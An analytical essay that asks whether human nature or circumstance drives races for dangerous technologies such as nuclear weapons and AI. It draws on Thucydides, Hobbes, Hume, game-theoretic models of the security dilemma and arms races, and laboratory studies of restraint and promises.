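# Whether human nature has changed enough to end the race for powerful technologies

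## The claim that human nature drives technological races

States, and more recently companies, have built dangerous technologies partly because they feared a rival would build them first. The atomic bomb is the usual example. A common explanation is that human nature leads people to distrust their rivals, seek dominance, and refuse to leave a powerful tool for someone else to acquire. Whether people have changed enough for rivals to hold back is largely an old question about war, and it came up again in 2026 with calls to slow AI development.

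Forecasts of technological races depend on what the forecaster thinks drives them. Someone who thinks people race by nature will give little weight to promises and will advise either enforcement or trying to win. Someone who blames the situation will ask whether anyone can change it. If people's values really have shifted, some rivals might hold back even without enforcement or a change in the situation. Forecasting a race can also make one more likely, because a government that believes its rival is bound to race has a reason to race too.

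Racing means developing a capability faster or less safely than one otherwise would, because a rival may get it first. Two laboratories that hurry because their researchers love the problem are not racing in this sense. Restraint means not developing, or deliberately slowing, a capability that one could pursue and that would bring some advantage. A country that goes without a nuclear bomb because it has no uranium is not showing restraint. A disposition is a lasting tendency, inherited or learned, to respond in a certain way to a given situation. It can exist even if that situation never arises. A glass on a shelf is still fragile, and a person can be disposed to distrust armed rivals without ever meeting one.

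### The argument in steps

With those terms, the argument from history runs as follows.

1. Rivals have raced for dangerous technologies before.
2. They raced because of dispositions that people widely share, such as fear of rivals and the desire for power and standing.
3. Those dispositions have not changed.
4. So rivals will race again when the next such technology comes within reach.

Arguments of this kind are common in political thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* gives the example of the belief that human nature rules out any broadly egalitarian society. Shapiro's *Human nature* (1998) contrasts such constraining views with views that human nature is malleable.

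Nobody disputes that some races have happened, so the open question for the first premise is how often rivals have raced when they could have. Answering it means counting cases of restraint as well as races.

The claim that shared dispositions caused the races is harder to establish. It could mean that the dispositions were enough by themselves, or that they were one cause among several, along with a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, bad intelligence, and the lack of any authority above the rivals. The relevant evidence includes letters and minutes from the people who made the decisions, laboratory games that put ordinary people into a simplified rivalry, and studies of how citizens and leaders judge threats. Cases of restraint count directly against the stronger reading, because if the dispositions were enough by themselves, people who had them would never have held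 back.

Testing the claim that the dispositions have not changed requires comparisons between generations or periods, which even a good experiment cannot provide alone. The 2026 calls to slow AI are relevant to the conclusion, but that case is still in progress, and the calls alone do not show that anyone has exercised restraint.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument must also assume that the next situation will resemble the earlier ones in whatever ways turned those dispositions into a race. Thucydides, Hobbes and Hume, the classical authors most naturally cited for the argument, all accept that circumstances affect what these dispositions lead to.

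### Fear as a motive

Thucydides, an Athenian, lived through the war that Athens and Sparta fought from 431 to 404 BC. In *On the writing of history*, a passage in his first book, he says the real cause of the war was the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this inspired in Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison made the remark famous as "Thucydides's Trap". The phrase first appeared in 2012, and within months China's president, Xi Jinping, had reportedly used it with Western visitors. In *Thucydides in the Age of Extremes*, Iori and Matijašić (2022) point out that Thucydides himself never wrote about traps, and add that Allison's interpretation contains plain mistakes.

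In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914), Athenian envoys at Sparta use the words "fear, honor, and interest" to defend their empire. They say these three motives kept them from giving it up, and that anybody else would have done the same. Thucydides admits that he made his speakers say what he thought each occasion demanded, while keeping to the general sense of what they really said. The envoys were excusing their own conduct, so it would be rash to treat the phrase as Thucydides's own theory of motivation.

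The Athenian envoys' reasoning is very close to that of a participant in a technological race. In Thomas Hobbes's translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they say they acted "chiefly for fear, next for honour, and lastly for profit". Some allies had already revolted, and Sparta had turned from friend to suspicious rival. The envoys explain that Athens could no longer safely give up its power, since every ally that broke away would have gone over to Sparta. Yet they also praise those who "respect justice more than their position compels them to do", so even they do not think that position alone determines how people act.

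Thucydides describes a cruder form of the same fear in *The Civil War at Corcyra*, his account of a massacre between factions in a Greek city. He writes that the duller men on each side did best. They knew their opponents were cleverer and expected to be outmanoeuvred, so they struck at once, while the clever ones assumed they would see any attack coming. But he names the lust for power, arising from greed and ambition, as the cause of these evils.

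In 1651, Hobbes made fear part of a general account of human conflict. *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of his *Leviathan*, starts from the claim that human beings are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others. Because people are about equally able, they have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies, and anyone who has something valuable must expect others to try to take it. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". He argues that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery before they grow dangerous. Diffidence is one of his three principal causes of quarrel, along with competition, which makes people attack for gain, and glory, which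 makes them attack for reputation.

Hobbes thinks that only some people love conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. The rest "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they cannot survive for long by defence alone, so they too must increase their power. A mostly peaceful population will therefore arm if it contains a few conquerors, or if people suspect it does. (Later writers use "Hobbesian trap" for a situation where both sides would prefer peace but each fears that the other will move first.) This is a problem for the claim that shared dispositions drive races, at least if those dispositions are taken to be aggressive. On Hobbes's account, the widely shared part may be no more than a wish to stay alive and some realism about what strangers might do.

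Hobbes says his account of conflict applies wherever people live "without a common power to keep them all in awe". Sovereigns always live that way with one another, and he compares them to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on each other. He found this tolerable because kings who arm their frontiers protect the industry of their subjects. But he was writing about forts and guns, and this justification looks much weaker for weapons that can destroy the subjects as well as the frontier.

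Hobbes does not blame human nature for any of this either. He says the desires are in themselves "no sin", and that some passions, the fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life, incline people to peace. People can then use reason to find terms they can agree on. To end the war of all against all, he proposes putting people under a common power, not changing their passions.

### A constant nature and changing conduct

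On whether people stay the same, Thucydides is the usual authority. The sufferings of civil war, he writes, will always recur "as long as the nature of mankind remains the same". In the same sentence he adds that they come in severer or milder form according to the case, and in the next he explains why. In peace and prosperity, states and individuals have better sentiments because no harsh necessity presses on them. War is a "rough master" that brings most people's characters down to the level of their fortunes. (A further chapter in this passage, on human nature breaking loose from the law, is probably not his. C. F. Smith's edition of the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919) notes that nearly all recent commentators bracket it as spurious.)

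Thucydides' more general remark about the future is hard to translate precisely. In Crawley's version, he hopes for readers who want to interpret a future that "in the course of human things" must resemble the past. The classicist Hunter Rawlings prefers "given the human condition". Neither phrase clearly refers to psychology alone, since scarcity and the existence of rival cities might also be part of the human condition. Rawlings (2012), in the lecture *A Possession for All Time*, nevertheless takes Thucydides to hold that human nature is not pretty and does not change. He also quotes an older scholar, Paul Shorey, whose summary is that conduct depends on both a few elementary appetites and the physical and social environment.

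In *Of Liberty and Necessity* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that human nature "remains still the same, in its principles and operations", and that the same motives always produce the same actions. He advised anyone who wanted to understand the Greeks and Romans to study the French and the English. He also argued that if a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, we would call him a liar as confidently as if he had reported centaurs.

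Hume's claim that human motives are constant supports the argument from history less than it seems to. His list of constant motives includes friendship, generosity and public spirit, and he says that people have these passions "mixed in various degrees". The kinds of motive could stay the same while their strength changed greatly. If distrust of foreigners were half as strong as it was in 1900, Hume's reader would still recognise it, but its strength may be what matters in a race. Hume also grants that people differ in character, and that differences in manners between ages and countries show the great force of custom and education. He asks how politics could be a science if laws and forms of government did not have a uniform influence on society. A uniform human nature is therefore a reason to expect that different institutions will reliably produce different conduct.

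The agreement of Thucydides, Hobbes and Hume counts for less than three separate observations would, because Hobbes and Hume both knew Thucydides's work. Hobbes spent years translating it, and Hume thought that real history began with its first page. Rawlings finds it hard to believe that Hume's claim about constancy did not come at least partly from Thucydides. None of the three could measure a disposition in one century and again in the next. Readers recognize the people they describe, which is good evidence that no motive has vanished but poor evidence about whether any has grown stronger or weaker.

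### Whether there is a fixed nature to appeal to

Karl Marx denied, in the sixth of his short 1845 theses on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, that the human essence is an abstraction lodged in the single individual. He wrote that in reality it is the ensemble of social relations. Marx apparently never meant to publish the theses in that form, according to *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* (2012), and Friedrich Engels made some corrections when he published them later. An aphorism cannot settle much, but this one marks a real disagreement with Hobbes, who treats the passions as fixed and changes what people do by putting a power over them. If Marx is right, the passions themselves come from the arrangements people live under, so a world of competing states and firms will produce competitive people, and changing those arrangements will in time change people's dispositions.

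Fear of rivals appears in both Greek cities and Stuart England, which were very different societies, and this suggests that the fear comes from human nature. A Marxist could answer that both had classes, property and armed neighbours, so they were alike in the ways that matter. The disagreement is hard to settle from history alone, because there are few records of societies without any of those things.

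A second doubt comes from biology. In 1986 the philosopher David Hull argued that humans have no nature, if a nature means an essence. Since Darwin, biologists have treated a species as a branch of a family tree. An animal belongs to it by descent, whatever its traits, so a puppy born without a tail is still a dog. Members of a species vary, and they rarely all share a trait that no other species has. Hull added that any such trait is temporary. Much of this is now widely accepted. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's book *What's Left of Human Nature*, the ideas that biology has given reason to reject include a common inner essence that explains why humans behave as they do.

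The argument about races does not depend on such an essence. It can rely on the more modest notion of human nature that Machery (2008) defends in *A Plea for Human Nature*, his reply to Hull. Machery accepts that Hull has refuted the essence, but he still takes human nature to be the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Describing it is like writing an entry in a field guide to birds. The properties need not belong to every human or only to humans, and they do not determine who counts as human. Walking on two legs is one of them, but the belief that water is wet is not, even though practically everyone holds it, because each person learns it and it has no evolutionary history of its own.

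Machery considers the objection that this is human nature in name only, since it no longer defines people or distinguishes them from animals. He answers that the label is still informative. Saying that bias against outsiders (his example) belongs to human nature means that the trait is common, that evolution explains why it is common, and that culture and social learning do not fully explain it.

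Machery's notion preserves the premise of shared dispositions, but anyone who says that racing comes from human nature in this sense needs evidence that the relevant dispositions evolved and are not simply learned from living in a world of armed states. The definition also no longer requires human nature to be permanent, and Machery says outright that it might change. That the dispositions have stayed the same is then an ordinary factual claim that could be false. In a broader sense, human nature includes every disposition that people widely share across societies, even learned ones, and so could change much faster.

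### Three things that could change

"Have people changed?" therefore combines three questions. The first is whether inherited dispositions have changed, which ordinarily takes many generations for a complex trait. The second is whether learned dispositions and values have changed through schooling, custom or bitter experience, which may take only a generation or two. The third is whether people are the same but their situations and institutions have changed, which a single treaty or a new means of inspection can bring about within a few years.

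The decline of duelling shows that conduct can change while inherited nature stays the same. In 1800, an English officer publicly called a liar might well have challenged his accuser to a duel. By 1900, the officer's great-grandson would have gone to a lawyer or done nothing. Presumably the insult hurt both men, since three or four generations are far too few for natural selection to have removed that reaction. But the great-grandson had learned to think duels absurd, and the army and the courts would have punished him for fighting one. Because values and institutions changed together, we cannot tell from this example alone which did more to end duelling.

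Racing may likewise stop without any change in people's dispositions. If two governments distrust each other as much as ever, but each gains a dependable way to see what the other is building, both may hold back where they would have raced before. The argument from history would then reach a false conclusion, even though its premise about unchanged dispositions was true.

Such a change can also be reversed. Hobbes remarks that civil war can reduce people who have lived under a peaceful government to the life of those who have no government. Restraint that depends on inspectors and treaties is likely to last only about as long as they do. Learned values might last a while longer, but Thucydides gives no reason to count on it. He describes how men at Corcyra came to call moderation unmanly and reckless daring loyal.

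## How fear of a rival turns into a race

Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants anything the other has. The political scientist John Herz described how in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He starts with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries that the others might attack or dominate it, so it acquires more power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which alarms the first group into acquiring still more power. No group can ever feel entirely safe, so none reaches a point where it clearly makes sense to stop. Herz called this the security dilemma.

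Herz's account of how this fear starts assumes little about human nature. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains that Herz traced the fear to uncertainty about what others intend, and that he repeatedly used this point to distinguish his view from that of Hans Morgenthau, another German exile who shaped the study of power politics in America. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, quotes Herz's denial that people have an innate "power instinct". Herz thought the instinct of self-preservation was enough. He also believed that most people feel pity, which is why he saw having to "kill or perish" as a dilemma.

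Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states seldom have ways of protecting themselves as harmless as bars on a house's windows. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Other countries therefore had good reason to fear it, even if British ministers meant no harm.

### Two choices and a threshold

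Jervis models the problem with a story from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but one who suspects that someone else will leave is better off chasing a rabbit himself. He might suspect that the other man doesn't understand the situation, will lose control of himself when a rabbit runs past, or has doubts about a third hunter. If he says any of this aloud, he gives the others a reason to doubt him.

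Two rivals close to developing a dangerous technology can likewise hold back or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one rival, ranked in the same order as the hunters'. The other rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, since it yields 4 if the rival also holds back and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3. This minimum probability is the trust threshold.

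Both sides like mutual restraint best. Yet if each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will hold back, both will race, and each will get a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 that mutual restraint would have given it. Each will see the other racing and may well conclude that its suspicion was justified.

If the rival races, racing too avoids a loss of 2 (the gap between 2 and 0). If the rival holds back, racing loses 1 (the gap between 4 and 3). The threshold is the avoided loss divided by the sum of the two losses, or 2/(2 + 1).

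Now suppose the technology is a weapon that would let its first owner permanently disarm the other side, so that holding back alone is worth −6. The avoided loss rises to 8 and the threshold to 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A government that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back would have held back before, but now it will race, even though neither its trust in the rival nor its character has changed.

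Danger can instead lower the threshold of trust a government needs to hold back. If a hurried race would probably end in disaster for both sides, racing together might be as bad as losing. If both outcomes are worth 0, a government that races gains nothing when its rival races and loses 1 when its rival does not. The threshold then falls to zero, and the government cannot gain by racing, however little it trusts its rival.

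So far, racing alone has been worth less than mutual restraint. If it is worth 5 instead of 3, and the other payoffs in the table stay the same, a government does better by racing whether its rival races (2 against 0) or holds back (5 against 4). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust is not enough to prevent a race, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do best by racing. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible again if the same players face the choice indefinitely. But if the first to get the technology gains a permanent lead, there may be no next round.

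In another variant, the game of Chicken, racing alone is the best outcome for a government and a shared race is the worst. A government that trusts its rival to hold back should therefore race rather than hold back too. It should give way only if it expects the rival to race, so each side has a reason to look reckless.

None of these shifts required anyone to become greedier, kinder or more afraid. Jervis gives the historical parallel of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had made his intentions clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. The Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to intervene in his neighbours' internal affairs, and British leaders rejected the idea. Geography explains much of this disagreement, so there is no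 need to assume that Austrians were more suspicious by nature.

A government can also make its rival slower to act out of fear. A rival can wait longer if it would lose less by being taken by surprise. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union built missiles that could survive an attack.

### How a few hostile rivals frighten the rest

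The threshold calculation takes *p* as given, but each side's estimate of *p* depends on what it thinks the other side is thinking. *Arms Races and Conflict*, a laboratory study by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), describes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a homeowner who confronts a burglar when both have guns. Each is tempted to shoot first and can guess that the other is tempted too, so the two are caught in the Hobbesian trap.

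Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) works out when such fear makes an arms race certain. Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds bears a cost, *c*. If it doesn't build and the other does, it loses a larger amount, *d*. Building alone also brings a small gain. Each government knows its own *c* but not the other's. The cost includes money and anything else that makes a leader more or less willing to arm. Moral scruples raise it, for example, and the prestige of leading a nuclear state lowers it. A few truly hostile governments have costs so low that they will build no matter what the other does, but the model allows them to be extremely rare.

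An example with invented numbers shows how the fear spreads. Suppose a government loses 10 if it is caught unarmed and gains 0.08 if it alone builds, and its cost of building, *c*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. One government in a hundred then has a cost below 0.08 and builds regardless. A government with a cost of 0.15 would stay unarmed if it knew its neighbour would too. But it faces a 1 per cent chance of losing 10, and avoiding that risk is worth 0.1. Adding the 99 per cent chance of gaining 0.08 brings the expected benefit of building to about 0.18, which exceeds its cost, so it builds.

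Just over 2 per cent of governments now build weapons. Every government can work this out and raises its estimate of the risk, so those that find weapons slightly more burdensome build them too. The share rises to nearly 4 per cent, then nearly 6, then 8. It passes half at the eleventh step, and at the fourteenth every government builds. Two peaceful governments will therefore both arm, even though each correctly believes that the other is 99 per cent likely to be peaceful.

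The fear needs somebody at every step to pass it on. If *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with costs of *c* or less, Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone must arm if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* for every possible cost. In words, each government must find arming worthwhile once all those with lower costs than its own have armed. Suppose instead that one government in a hundred is hostile and the other ninety-nine all have costs between 6 and 8. None of the ninety-nine will arm until it puts the chance of facing an armed rival at about 60 per cent, so the fear never gets past the hostile few. (Both sides might still arm because each simply expects the other to, but they no longer have to.)

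In this model, the race could stop even if some fanatics remained, which matters because getting rid of all of them would be hopeless. It would be enough if governments that are now mildly reluctant to arm became strongly reluctant. But a fall in the average willingness to arm might have no effect if governments still ranged continuously from eager to unwilling.

Distrust also has to be mutual. If everybody knew one government's true cost of arming, the chain would break. Talk can help too, even though every government has a reason to sound peaceful whatever it plans, because it wants its rival to stay unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which moderately tough governments say they are hawks, while both peaceful and hostile ones say they are doves. Two self-declared hawks then hold back, since each knows that a hostile government would have claimed to be a dove. If one claims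 to be a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. Two self-declared doves usually hold back, though occasionally a hostile government arms while a peaceful one does not. When hostile governments are rare enough, such talk cuts the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

Diplomats seem unlikely to follow this script. In a later survey, *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude that when striking first brings an advantage, rivals generally cannot escape the trap without a binding peace treaty. Real leaders may not reason through fourteen steps, and laboratory games are a better guide to what people do when they feel this kind of fear.

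### Racing to build something dangerous

In the arms race model, weapons threaten only the other side. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman consider a technology that could bring disaster on everyone, including whoever builds it. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but they say their model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

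Several teams compete to build AI. Each has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

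In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by *μ*. With enmity *e* between teams, winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the reduction only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. Once they choose less than full safety, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the level of safety.

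Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

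The percentages depend on made-up scales, so only the direction of change means much. More teams make a disaster more likely in every column, even though the teams are no more reckless by temperament. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

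Knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger because it tells teams when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance unless it cuts corners, and a leader who sees a rival close behind must cut them to stay ahead. (When both enmity and *μ* are low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves, but teams that know nothing are never worse off.)

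Jervis recommends inspection as a way out of the security dilemma. That seems to conflict with this result, but the two concern different information. Confirming that the rival is holding back raises *p* and may lift it over the threshold, whereas a report that the rival is two months from success might start a sprint. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

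No team in this model can decide against building the technology, and all the teams agree about how dangerous it is. The model therefore helps explain a good deal about why racers neglect safety, but it can't be used to judge whether they might have stayed out of the race.

### Where psychology enters

All these calculations depend on a leader's guess about what the rival will do and judgement of how bad it would be to lose. The leader's temperament can strongly influence both.

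Leaders can guess wrong about a rival because they fail to imagine how it sees them. In 1949 a Senate committee questioned the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, about the treaty that created NATO. He replied that any nation that claimed to be the treaty's target should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common mistake, in which leaders who know that their own intentions are defensive assume that the rival knows it too, and so take its alarm as proof of bad intentions. Their estimate of *p* falls, even though a frightened but peaceful rival would have reacted in the same way.

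People who agree about the rival can still disagree about how bad it would be to lose. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". In the example's terms, one group put the value of holding back alone near 0 and the other near −6. Such disagreements are partly about facts, but Jervis observes that people who agree on the facts may also differ in how much they would give up for a little more security.

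A leader who wants glory, or who enjoys seeing the rival humbled, may value racing alone at 5 rather than 3, which is enough to turn a situation that trust could resolve into a prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill has the opposite effect. Jervis notes that if each side comes to care about the other's welfare, it benefits from mutual restraint both through its own gain and through the other's. Lower enmity has a similar effect in the AI model, where halving it cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

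Estimates of the danger may be the easiest of these to change, because evidence can change them. A government that believes a shared race would be as bad as losing has a threshold of zero, so it will hold back whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival doubts the danger but knows that the government believes in it, the rival can count on that restraint. With the original payoffs, the rival will then hold back too, so one convinced side is enough. But a rival that values winning above mutual restraint will take advantage.

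People sometimes overlook a possible outcome. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, discussed whether to build a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

A race is therefore poor evidence about the racers' characters. A government may race because its trust is ordinary but the threshold is 8/9, or because it is unusually suspicious and its trust falls below even 2/3. It is hard to tell which from the decision alone.

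### Waltz's case for blaming the situation

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school of international relations, thought it was a mistake to blame recurring conflict on human nature. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he sorted explanations of war into three "images": human nature, the state, and the system of states. According to Clarkson, Waltz objected to the first because aggression varies with circumstances, and a human nature that stays the same cannot explain why people fight at some times and live in peace at others.

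Waltz found this objection in Rousseau, who had used it against Hobbes. If destructive hatred were part of human nature, Rousseau wrote, a man would be anguished at the birth of his own children, and his first impulse on finding another man asleep would be to kill him. Rousseau imagined the earliest humans as solitary creatures who wanted to survive and disliked seeing others suffer. In his account, conflict arose after floods and earthquakes forced them to live closer together.

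In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz went further and argued that the situation shapes the actors themselves. States that neglect their own security tend not to last, and the others copy whatever works for strong states. Even rulers who come to power hoping to remake the world mostly change their ways in office. If Waltz is right, some of the suspicion people attribute to human nature is learned, much as Marx would have expected.

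Waltz's objection to human nature as an explanation also counts against his own. States have had no authority above them throughout the modern period, yet they have raced at some times and not at others. Waltz had accepted something like this in his first book, where he called the structure of the system a "permissive condition" of war. Oxygen permits fires in the same sense, but it doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door did not. A constant human nature might be just as necessary, but it can't explain such differences either. Explaining a particular race also requires factors that vary, such as the technology, the geography and what each side believes.

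A deeper reply is that structure has no effect until somebody perceives it. The lack of a world government cannot frighten anyone who never thinks about what others might do tomorrow. Clarkson draws this point from Rousseau himself, whose earliest humans lived entirely in the present and so had nothing to compete over. On this reading, the security dilemma requires both the lack of a common authority and anxiety about other people's future intentions. Better information does not easily cure that anxiety, because even the few insiders who may know what a government plans to do now cannot know what their successors will want.

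Waltz's defenders can answer that any creature able to plan ahead will feel this anxiety, so it explains no more of the variation than the system does. They can add that leaders who misjudge their surroundings lose out to rivals, so perceptions should become roughly accurate. The second answer is weaker for technological races, because competition can correct mistakes only over many rounds and the contest for a decisive new weapon may happen only once.

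Whether fear or greed is driving a rival also affects how to respond to it, because concessions may reassure a frightened government but embolden a greedy one. Between the world wars, Britain and France had to judge which was driving Germany. According to Jervis, France saw Germany as the greater threat and was at first willing to give up more for its own security, so it kept a larger army and reacted quickly to German assertiveness. Geography may explain some of the difference, since France shared a land border with Germany and Britain did not, but beliefs mattered too. Partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War, the British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

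## What would count as evidence that people have changed

Restraint is no better evidence of people's character than racing is. When a government could build a dangerous weapon but doesn't, the cause may be a change in inherited dispositions, in learned values, or only in beliefs, incentives or institutions. Or nothing may have changed, and the weapon offered so little that leaders in any century would have rejected it.

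These explanations lead to different predictions. If inherited dispositions changed, the change should appear in countries with very different schools and governments. It should also have been slow, so a turn to restraint within one lifetime counts against this explanation. If learned values changed, restraint should be more common among people with a certain upbringing and should last for a while after inspections end. If only beliefs, incentives or institutions changed, the same leaders should resume racing soon after they receive alarming intelligence or a treaty lapses. If the technology was easy to give up, researchers should find few advocates and little argument in the records, and the same people should race for something they want more.

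It is easy to explain restraint in a way that fits the facts without checking whether another explanation fits them better. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, examined 56 articles from two environmental politics journals. Only 10 made some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none assessed which explanation would make that evidence most likely.

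### Restraint that is hard to explain away

The best evidence that people have changed is behavior that would be very surprising if they hadn't. Restraint counts only if it required a sacrifice from whoever exercised it. The research group AI Impacts collects possible examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) reviews three cases with hundreds of billions of dollars or more at stake. But much of that value would have been spread across society, and it was unclear whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted much.

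Restraint is better evidence of good intentions when it requires a larger sacrifice, because people with hostile aims can also show restraint when they give up little by it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned players to be "benign", earning most when both sides cooperated, or "hostile", earning most by exploiting a cooperative partner. Each pair played two rounds, with the stakes in the first ranging from a fifth to twice those in the second. At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, because hostile players were often willing to cooperate once so they could cheat later. At the highest stakes, the benign players' share was nearly 85 per cent.

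High stakes also frighten benign players, and fewer of them cooperated. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60 to 80 per cent of pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. Risky restraint is therefore informative but rare, and people who would like to hold back often won't.

Restraint is also stronger evidence that people have changed if rivals cannot verify it. Where inspectors can see into both sides' laboratories, inspection may fully explain why each side holds back. A government that holds back in secret gets no reassurance in return and no credit for good behaviour. The best evidence for a historian is therefore nearly useless to the rival, who may learn of it only when the archives open.

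Restraint is also stronger evidence of change when the side holding back fears that it is behind, because it has the most to fear from standing still, while a leader can pause at little risk. The side must still have a chance of winning, or it is merely giving up. It must also stop by itself rather than just call for everyone to stop, since a freeze would suit a country that is losing.

Finally, the restraint should last through a crisis and a change of leaders. Four years of restraint might be due to one cautious president, but forty years would not be. A crisis makes waiting seem riskier and lowers trust, so if restraint ends when the first crisis comes, it probably depended on calm conditions.

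Even restraint that passes all these tests could come from a change in beliefs rather than in human nature. A government that believes a race would destroy both it and its rival will hold back even when it could race in secret, when it is behind, and under any leader who shares that belief. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would want meeting minutes showing that the leaders thought they could win safely and still chose not to race.

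Experimenters can control far more than historians can. If later generations behave differently in the same task, with the same payoffs, neither the situation nor an easy choice can explain the difference. Beliefs still could, because people may cooperate more when they have come to expect cooperation. Yoder and Haynes measured these beliefs after the first round by paying players 50 cents for correctly guessing whether their partner was benign and asking how sure they were. If later generations cooperated more even at the same level of stated trust, that would be good evidence of a changed disposition, though probably a learned one. Even then, a difference found among students playing for a dollar might not hold among ministers deciding on a weapon.

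### Promises and conditional offers

Leaders often say that a technology worries them, or that they would stop developing it if their rivals did. Such statements are weak evidence either way, because leaders are about equally likely to make them whether or not people's dispositions have changed. Some leaders in a race mean what they say, but a cynical leader can say the same things without giving anything up, even when offering to stop, as long as the rival refuses.

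The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate conveys nothing in a stag hunt where each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of his own plans. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair sent a written message saying what they intended to do. In three versions of the stag hunt, with trust thresholds from 2/3 to 7/8, senders who promised to cooperate did so 94 per cent of the time. Without messages, players cooperated only 35 per cent of the time. But in a prisoner's dilemma, 90 per cent of all choices were defections, even though senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time.

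Aumann was wrong about the stag hunt, at least in this laboratory. But the result does not make promises good evidence about character, because similar students sending similar messages kept their word in one game and mostly broke it in the other. The payoffs explain the difference. Promises are also less reliable in some versions of the stag hunt. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, only 52 per cent of those who announced cooperation had actually chosen it. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) describes an experiment in which both players sent messages at once. They announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time and cooperated 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they could not communicate.

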